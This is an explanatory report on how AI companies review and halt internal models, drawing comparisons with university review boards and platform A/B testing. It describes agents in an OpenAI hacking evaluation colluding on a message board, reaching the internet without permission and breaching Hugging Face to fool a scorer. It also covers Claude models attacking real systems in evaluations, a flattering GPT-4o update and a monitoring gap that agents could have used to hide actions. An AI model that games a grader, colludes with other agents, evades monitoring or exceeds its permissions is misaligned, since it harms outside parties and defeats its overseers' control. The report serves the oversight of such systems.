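Anthropic's criteria also leave more room for argument than they used to. The first version of its policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 policy instead requires an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That could well be right, but a reviewer who wants to refuse can no longer simply point to a missing safeguard, and may have to make a convincing case about what competitors would do.

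The company can also change its rules, although the board has to approve the changes and consult the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. In an earlier case, a set of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and the company extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing, according to its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The lapse was trivial and the longer interval may have produced better tests, but a university department that missed its IRB's deadline couldn't set the next one itself.

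In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Before such use, an internal governance body must find that the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) is adequate.

**Microsoft** leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as revised in February 2026, requires tests for early signs of dangerous abilities during training, after training and before deployment. Staff must then make the case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft promises to pause development as well as deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. However, the formal approval is for deployment, and the framework has no separate approval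 for internal use.

| Arrangement | What goes to review | Who decides | Main criterion | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University IRB | Research on people, with some exemptions | A board with at least one outside member | Risks reasonable for the benefits, plus consent and fairness | Yes, and university officials can't overrule it |
| Facebook, 2016 | All research, but the group of five sees only what leads refer | A research lead or the group | Clear benefits, and an answer to each downside | Yes, under rules the company wrote |
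| OpenAI | Models before release, and some internal uses | Leadership, with advice from the safety group | Remaining risk is acceptable | The group's refusal doesn't bind leadership |
| Anthropic | Internal models with significantly higher risks than earlier ones | Chief executive and scaling officer | Benefits justify the risks | The board and Trust have a required vote only in the exceptional case |
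| Google DeepMind | Large-scale internal use above certain capability levels | An internal governance body | An adequate safety case | Yes, under rules the company wrote |
| Microsoft | The most capable models, at several stages | Executive officers or their delegates | Low or medium risk, outweighed by benefits | Yes, under rules the company wrote |

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the people with the final say are also responsible for the company's success. One advantage is that they have the authority to require demanding safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began requiring a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. A mid-level ethics committee could hardly impose that on the company's most expensive activity. But someone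 else could hold the power to refuse approval. Executives could keep control of the budget while a board committee, or someone it appoints, held a veto over new internal uses.

Reviewers also need some protection from reorganization. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Whichever account is right, nothing outside the company would have prevented OpenAI from disbanding the team. Anthropic's policy protects staff from retaliation for reporting violations and lets them report to someone other than the scaling officer, but it doesn't give reviewers a vote.

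### What companies said they required

In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, published companies' answers to more practical questions than their frameworks usually cover. One question was whether outside safety tests had finished before a model went into broad internal use. In the July 2025 round, one company answered that they had finished only afterwards. Another answered that the outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it) had all finished beforehand.

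A later round that year included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The companies again differed on whether outside tests came before or after. When the Future of Life Institute asked what testing each company required for broad internal use, one said it had no formal risk management requirements, and another said it required the same effort as for public release. OpenAI cited its framework, which would require extra safeguards for Critical models during development, and said it had no such models.

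The institute also asked companies which safeguards from a list they applied to internal use. One company said it filtered harmful requests and gave helpful-only models only to staff with a research need, for a limited time. Another said it restricted access in the same way and kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. Neither ticked live monitoring or analysis of every internal interaction. A third company said its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

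Companies filled in the survey themselves, so their flattering answers deserve some caution. The most reliable answer is probably the admission of having no formal requirements, since no company gains by making that up.

OpenAI's answer became outdated in less than a year, when Astra reached the Critical level. The hack of Hugging Face showed a more basic weakness in waiting for a model to cross a threshold. Constantin reported that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If reviewers decide how closely to watch a model based on how capable they think it is, an underestimate removes both the restriction and the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

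### A survey of 16 colleagues

Estimates of a model's capability can rest on little evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests for autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR examines the survey in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

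The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" would not be enough to call the risk very low.

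Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR more accurately reported that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not given a direct answer.

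METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even if every conversation was fair, the procedure would bias the result toward lower risk, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If someone misread the question in a way that understated the risk, they got no message and the mistake stayed in the total. The survey's wording probably added to the bias. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

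METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. An internal-only model would have no public record, so its reviewers would have little besides the company's own tests and the opinions of colleagues, which is the evidence METR found inadequate.

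The changes METR suggests are easy to make. Anthropic could ask more people, let them give any percentage, use neutral wording and report how long each person had worked with the model. It could also track other signs, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power. A good IRB would send back a university study with a questionnaire like this one.

### Auditing the reviewers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors check the review process itself. Internal auditors examine whether a company's controls work, and they report directly to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Listed companies and banks have had them for decades. They would leave reviewers to decide whether a model should go ahead, and would check whether the review took place, whether it covered what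 it should have, and whether anyone acted on it.

The proposal has three levels of audit:

- **Models:** whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. These audits are the most direct, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest.
- **Systems:** whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily use. Ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills.
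- **Governance:** who can approve a model, who can override a safeguard and whether warnings reach the board. These arrangements change slowly, so the findings last longer.

Auditing systems looks the most promising for internal models. An auditor could have compared the models running at OpenAI with a list of those being monitored, and found the one that later escaped. That comparison doesn't require correctly estimating what the model can do, which OpenAI failed to do. Auditing Anthropic's survey would have required someone who understood questionnaires, but not much expertise in AI.

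Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about three generations of models between visits. They suggest checking different controls on different schedules, with some checked continuously. They also favor a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Outsiders would be more independent, but giving them logs and code increases the risk of a leak. They also discuss an earlier concern that auditors will struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

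Some of this oversight already exists. Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Anthropic has promised regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and roughly once a year a third party will check whether it followed the main procedures. That check doesn't assess whether the decisions were sound, so a company could pass it after approving a dangerous model, as long as it followed the procedures. Anthropic's Trust can ask for an outside review of substance, but had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, as thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

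Auditors can't refuse a plan. If they find that executives overruled the safety group, they can tell the board, but a board that agrees with the executives can choose not to act. Auditors could still supply the figures missing from Facebook's account: how many plans reviewers saw, how many they refused or changed, and how often someone overruled them. A company could publish those numbers without revealing anything about its models.

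## Staged exposure and the decision to stop

Reviewers have to approve or reject a plan before anyone has seen its effects. Platform teams expect some of those decisions to be wrong, so they also limit the damage a bad change can do once it is live.

Suppose a social network wants to launch a new way of ranking posts. In a staged rollout, it shows the new ranking to 1% of users, checks the results, and then moves to 5%, 50% and finally everyone. The checks include guardrail metrics, which limit how much harm the team will accept even if the new ranking gets people to read more, as it hopes. For example, the team may decide in advance that the share of visits ending in a crash may not rise by more than 0.1 percentage points. In obvious cases, such as when crashes pass that limit, software automatically returns everyone to the old ranking without waiting for an engineer. The company can also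 keep a control group of perhaps 5% of users on the old ranking for months after everyone else has moved. This can reveal slow effects, like the drop in activity that Facebook found after two years of a feed with fewer quality controls.

### LinkedIn's ramping method

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn exposed users to its experiments, of which it was running more than 5,000 a year. Each increase in the share of users who get the new version is a "ramp". The average experiment took four ramps of about six days each, or nearly a month, and in 2015 LinkedIn's teams used more than 300 different sequences of ramps. Teams waited about as long at 5% of users as at 50%, so they were probably not thinking much about the purpose of each ramp.

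SQR stands for speed, quality and risk. The method divides a rollout into four phases, and most experiments need only the first two:

1. Small early ramps limit the damage if something is wrong. The team moves on as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for a statistically significant result.
2. At the "maximum power ramp", usually half of all users, the team measures the effect. It stays there for at least a week, because a one-day test overrepresents heavy users and some effects fade as the novelty wears off.
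3. Further ramps of a day or less check that the servers can handle the load.
4. A holdout of a small group, usually for more than a month, shows whether the effect lasts. LinkedIn recommends it only when the team knows what it wants to learn.

Half is the best share for measurement because, if a share q of users gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to

1 / [q(1 − q)]

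This is 4 when q is 0.5 and about 21 when q is 0.05. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.3 times as large at 5% as at 50%.

A slow rollout can do more harm than a fast one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks would cost 1.4% of one day's revenue (0.10 × 14 × 1%), and the team still couldn't detect the loss. Testing it on 50% of users for two days would cost 1.0% of one day's revenue, and the team would detect the loss.

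This argument assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users exposed and the length of exposure. That is true of lost revenue, but not of the damage one badly placed agent can do. LinkedIn also accepts a greater chance of missing a harmful effect during the early ramps because few people are exposed, and an AI company can't safely do the same.

AI companies can still borrow the idea of stages, if each stage adds access instead of users. A model might begin in a sealed environment, then read the company's code, then edit it with a person approving each change, and only later work unattended. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI took a related approach with an internal model after safety failures, restoring limited access to it and widening that access later. OpenAI said this let it find and fix gaps first. One problem it described was a command that would have ended every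 process the model had permission to end on a machine. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI still considers tests before deployment essential, but says that deployment reveals behavior they miss.

### Looking at the results more than once

A staged rollout requires repeated checks, and each check is another opportunity to mistake random variation for a real effect. The usual 5% significance threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate only if the team checks the data once. If the team checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the rate is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% or so for five separate experiments (1 − 0.95⁵) because each check includes the data from earlier ones. If the team checks daily for 20 days under the same stopping rule, the rate reaches about 25%.

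Sequential testing fixes this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. One standard correction, from the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses the same threshold at every look, about 1.6% for five looks. Another, from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, starts very strict and relaxes to about 4% at the last look, so only a very strong result can end the test early. Both keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

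A company may reasonably accept more false alarms when it is looking for harm, because a false alarm on a guardrail delays a launch, whereas a missed harm leaves people with a harmful product. But with 200 guardrails, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless change would set off about ten alarms at every check, and engineers would soon learn to ignore them.

### What a clean record can't rule out

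Better thresholds don't help with events too rare to appear in the data at all. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 runs, and its developer tests it 1,000 times. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful run is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

About nine times in ten, then, the developer would see a perfect record. A perfect record does rule out very high rates. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the developer can ask which rate p would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

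(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, or one run in 330. That upper bound is 30 times the true rate in this example. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

If an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a particular harm during a task, it would take about 30,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of the harm occurring even once. A test of 1,000 runs would probably miss it. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. If each of them had that same chance of causing the harm during its task, about three would do so.

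Running more tests helps, but counting attempts may take fewer runs. If an agent tries to reach forbidden systems and succeeds once in every 100 attempts, then for a harm that occurs in one run in 10,000, the agent will make an attempt in about one run in 100. A thousand test runs would show about ten attempts. The guardrail for an internal model should probably be on the model's attempts, including those that fail. Counting attempts works badly for a harm that succeeds the first time a model tries it.

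All this arithmetic assumes that agents don't affect one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research about the hack of Hugging Face, describes a case where that assumption was badly wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. One of them started the main message board that agents used in the attack. More than 50 others had joined within a few hours, and roughly 1,200 within five days. Testing agents one at a time could have estimated how often an agent would start such a board, but not how many would join.

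### The GPT-4o update

Companies sometimes get a warning in time and release the product anyway. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its ChatGPT chatbot. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and could encourage people's anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day, which took about 24 hours.

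OpenAI explained on May 2 that its automated tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh their vague impression against the encouraging test results. It trusted the results, which it later called the wrong decision.

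The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured whether people were pleased with the model. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model had already partly learned to please people. A guardrail metric would have helped only if someone had thought to measure flattery separately.

OpenAI said it would now explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the company couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised more hands-on testing, specific tests for flattery, and an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. This gives more weight to hunches, which seems right, though a company can't stop a launch for every one.

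The update lasted only a few days, partly because so many people used it and complained. If OpenAI had kept the model for internal use, only its staff could have noticed the problem.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face hack

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was used only inside OpenAI. In the first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", and a week later clarified that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a few employees used it. In July, the company was testing how well this model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, with their safeguards reduced.

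The technical report OpenAI published in August and the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together describe what people at OpenAI saw and what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance |
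| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents in a hacking evaluation, who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents' activity crashed a shared internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter access |
| July 7 | None recorded | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
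| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security alert reported unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
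| July 21 | Hugging Face's and OpenAI's findings now matched | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

The agents had internet access again within about a day of the restart, and they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had launched further groups of agents on July 10 and 11. In a staged rollout, someone would have checked how the first group was behaving before launching the next.

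The late May sign may have been the best opportunity, since it came more than six weeks before the break-in. It was also the easiest to dismiss, because a researcher might have seen one agent leaving a note for another as a curiosity and may not have known of any effects outside the company. Some agents had already used exposed Hugging Face login details in late May, during unrelated work, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish that staff knew this at the time. The company has found no evidence connecting this earlier activity to the July intrusion.

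The decision on June 27 is understandable but harder to defend. Responders traced the alert to a hacking evaluation, which is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they had an innocent explanation. But it explained only where the activity came from. Taking part in the evaluation did not entitle the agents to talk to one another or probe the company's network.

On July 5, responders faced an outage and a security breach. They treated the incident as a security problem and closed the weakness they had found, which also cleared the message board. Evaluations resumed two days later. The fix blocked one route the agents had used but did not make them any less likely to look for others.

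That inclination arose because agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. A limit on each agent's effort would have ended many runs on these tasks earlier, but the evaluation was meant to measure the most the models could do, and a tight limit would have made it less informative.

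OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans in their reasoning. But this is a test on a known incident, after a long investigation into what to look for, so the next incident could well be harder to catch.

### What the outside review covered

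Within days, people were pressing for a fuller account. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted far more detail so that people could learn from the case. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate while its own inquiry was still running. Three researchers spent six days at its offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

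In its first statement about the attack, OpenAI described models trying to get the test solutions from Hugging Face. METR found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they were trying to fool that check. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

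The material was too large for the three reviewers to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers say no redaction was important to their conclusions except where they note it.

The scope of the review matters more than the redactions for understanding the decision to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as July 7 to 13. METR explains that the period OpenAI formally set began on June 26, but almost all the transcripts its team read were from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation or its plans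 for preventing a repeat. The reviewers could independently describe what the agents did, but the public still has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the evaluation continue in June or restarted it in July.

### The pauses that followed

Shutting the models down was slow even after OpenAI decided to do it. By July 23, the company had reported that all work with the family of internal models was shut down. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

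OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Other work restarted case by case, with safety research first. "Pause" therefore covered several different measures, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, more carefully reported a pause in "some aspects" of training. OpenAI acted partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking.

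In September, another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. This time OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

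In May, unintended internet access was among the signs that did not lead to a halt. By September, the same kind of sign was enough for OpenAI to stop its most important work. The pause in between had shown that the company could survive one, and the Hugging Face case had shown what could happen without one. It would be encouraging if the change lasted, but so far it has been tested for only a few months, under intense public attention.

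### A stopping rule for internal models

OpenAI's sequence of decisions suggests what a stopping rule would have to include. No regulator or company seems to have adopted exactly this rule, so most of what follows is inferred from the incident and platform practice.

The stopping rule should begin by naming specific signals, because staff who must decide from scratch whether something is alarming will often find a reason to carry on. Three good candidates are an agent reaching a network it has no permission to use, communication between agents that should be separate, and an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it. All three had occurred at OpenAI by June 26. A fourth signal should be any failure of the monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate pilot review, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.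 OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

The list of signs that would each trigger a stop has to be short, because Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and no company would stop work for every one. Less serious signs could instead be counted against a limit, as with a guardrail metric, so that an unusual number of minor attempts also triggers a stop.

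Once a named signal appears, the default should be to stop. Platforms usually do the opposite with anything short of a guardrail breach, letting a test run until the evidence against it is convincing. That makes sense when the harm is small and easy to reverse. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the cost of letting a real problem continue, and C the cost of pausing. Pausing is then worthwhile when

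p × H > C, or p > C/H

If a day's pause costs $1 million and a break-in at another company would cost $200 million, responders should pause whenever the probability of a real problem is above 0.5%. At those costs, the on-call staff on June 27 could have been 95% sure that nothing was wrong and still have been mistaken to let the evaluation continue. Nobody knows the cost of a break-in precisely, which is a reason to choose the signals that trigger a pause in advance instead of asking an engineer to estimate that cost during an alert.

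OpenAI has since moved toward this default. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That limit could have prevented much of what agents did after the alert on July 19. About five and a half hours passed before the first attempt to stop the evaluation, and in that time the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of a machine in its research infrastructure.

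The new rule's weak point is the definition of a false alarm. If "this is only the hacking evaluation" counts as a reason to call an alarm false, the rule would have allowed the June decision. Responders should have to show that the agents' behavior was permitted, which is harder than identifying the run it came from. The company should also record every alarm that staff dismiss, so that someone else can check a sample. If nobody answers an alert, the run should end automatically. OpenAI says it is working on this and on tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

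The on-call responder also needs clear authority to stop the run without first getting agreement from the research team or an executive, and should not be penalized if the pause turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting should be harder than stopping, requiring approval from someone who isn't responsible for the run's schedule and evidence about the agents' behavior as well as the repair. In July, OpenAI restarted after fixing the weakness it knew about. In September, it first had agents attack the new defenses, which is a much better test but still can't rule out a rare failure.

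OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. When it published its technical report in August, it was still working out which behaviors would require escalation and which teams had to respond.

None of this would have helped much if the people who saw the signs couldn't reach the people making decisions. One team saw the message board in May, and responders found one during an alert in June, but in July the leaders handling the outage still didn't understand that agents were coordinating. OpenAI says that new kinds of agent behavior did not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents, so it is creating a shared process for both. The simplest version would be a single log of strange agent behavior, open to researchers and security staff, that responders must search before they close an alert or approve a restart. Employees should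 also be able to send a concern directly to whoever can stop the run, since a manager with a deadline may not pass it on.

Warnings can also come from outside the company. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI knew it was running agents with unusual hacking ability. If OpenAI had had a standing instruction to search its own records after any such announcement, it might have identified the agent before July 20. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face on July 17, but only to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

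## How hidden failures became known

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had missed it, the public might never have heard about it. A hidden failure becomes known only if someone discovers it and someone who knows then tells outsiders. In the best-known platform cases, the company knew and kept quiet, but AI companies in 2026 often didn't know about their own failures for months, so the remedies have to be partly different.

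### How outsiders learned what platforms had done

Some experiments became known because the companies that ran them published the results, as Facebook did with its emotion study and OkCupid did with its false match scores. Facebook published almost two and a half years after its experiment. Publication gives outsiders more detail than any other route, but the company chooses what to publish.

People affected by a test can also notice it themselves. In October 2017, Facebook moved publishers' posts out of the main feed in six countries. Within days, the Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik used public counts of likes, comments and shares to report that the 60 largest Slovak media pages were getting about a quarter of their usual interactions. The loss was sudden, large and visible in public numbers, and everyone knew which company to ask. A test that reduced each publisher's readership by 3%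 would probably have escaped notice.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies. On the best-known slide, from 2019, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems studied, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

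Facebook had a point, since asking girls what caused a problem gives much weaker evidence than an experiment. Some of the leaked material favored the company. In one experiment, Facebook nearly switched off the ranking of posts for a small share of users, who then hid far more of the posts they saw. But outsiders could debate this only because they had the documents. Most employees had been able to read many of them on Facebook's internal network, and after the leak the company closed some of its discussion groups to most staff.

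Court cases reveal hidden failures more slowly. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The public learned of this in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta dropped the research and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the result, although some of its researchers thought the finding was valid. A Meta spokesperson said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

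The objection to the method has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may report feeling better. The filing also came from Meta's opponents, who chose what to quote. However, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2020, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported a small improvement in well-being. So Meta hid little about Facebook's effects by keeping its own study private, but it did hide that it had seen such a result and stopped investigating.

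A company may also discover an old problem in its own records. In 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos by 60% to 80% for two years. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, instead of by all views. If ten people start a video, four leave within three seconds, and the ten watch for 60 seconds in total, the true average is 6 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 10. A wider internal review then found other errors. Advertisers sued, citing internal documents to allege that staff had known about the mistake for more than a year before the company admitted it. Facebook called the suit meritless and later settled it for $40 million. When a company says it has just found a problem, someone should also check when it actually found it.

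### What an A/B test can prove in court

Most US lawsuits over social media used to fail because of Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Konstantino's *The Tort of Moving Fast and Breaking Things* argues that plaintiffs should treat a platform as a manufactured product with a defective design, and that A/B tests will be crucial evidence in such cases. The tests can show that the company knew its design was harmful and help prove that the design caused the harm.

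Knowledge is the easier of these to prove. Suppose a platform tests a new style of notification and finds that teenagers who get it use the app more after midnight. The company then has dated records of what the team expected (the test plan), what it learned (the results), and what it did next (the launch decision). If it had never run the test, it could say it didn't know about the effect.

In its 2022 complaint against Credit Karma, the Federal Trade Commission said the company had tested two ways of describing users' chances of getting a credit card, "pre-approved" and "excellent odds". More people clicked on "pre-approved", so the company used it, although almost a third of those who applied were turned down. The test was useful to the commission because it showed that the company had chosen the wording for its effect, even though the test did not measure whether anyone was misled.

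Causation is harder, because an A/B test measures an average and a plaintiff is one person. If 10% of teenagers with the old notifications sleep badly, and 12% of those with the new ones do, the notifications have a real effect. But for a teenager in the second group who sleeps badly, the chance that the notifications are to blame is only

(0.12 − 0.10) / 0.12 ≈ 0.17

This assumes that the new notifications didn't help anybody else sleep. Civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on this evidence alone the rate would have to double before a single teenager could win. A state suing on behalf of its whole population is in a better position, since two extra cases per hundred among a million teenagers is 20,000 extra cases. Konstantino counts 41 states and the District of Columbia among those suing Meta.

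Meta has since lost the New Mexico case, with its $375 million verdict, and the California case over addictive design. Jurors saw internal documents in both trials, but the verdicts don't show which documents persuaded them, so it's hard to say how much any A/B test mattered. Even so, the company's lawyers can see that research into harm can cost a great deal of money if it later reaches a jury, and that a company that never does the research has none to disclose.

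Some evidence suggests that Meta responded to this incentive. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. According to the documents, Meta's lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects after Haugen's leak. Researchers were advised to describe their findings more vaguely or to involve lawyers, which can make communications privileged and keep them out of court. Meta denied suppressing research and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. Meta could have approved these studies and still discouraged researchers from writing down the worst results.

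US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they can't do much about a measurement that nobody took. Missing measurements matter more for internal models than they did for platforms, because outsiders could run some platform experiments themselves. Allcott and colleagues, for example, paid people to leave Facebook and measured the effects, but no outsider can repeat a week of an internal agent's work.

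### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own hacking evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the first day and had found three incidents by the second day. It began notifying the affected organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30.

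All three incidents occurred in exercises built by an outside testing company, Irregular. Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
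- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
- **An internal research model** couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realizing that the target was real. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Anthropic did not intend to release this model.

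The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic missed it for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, but this didn't lead anyone to trace the package to Claude.

In August, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. This was largely luck, since Anthropic found them only because it had to gather transcripts for METR to review. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the incident on September 9, about eight months after it happened.

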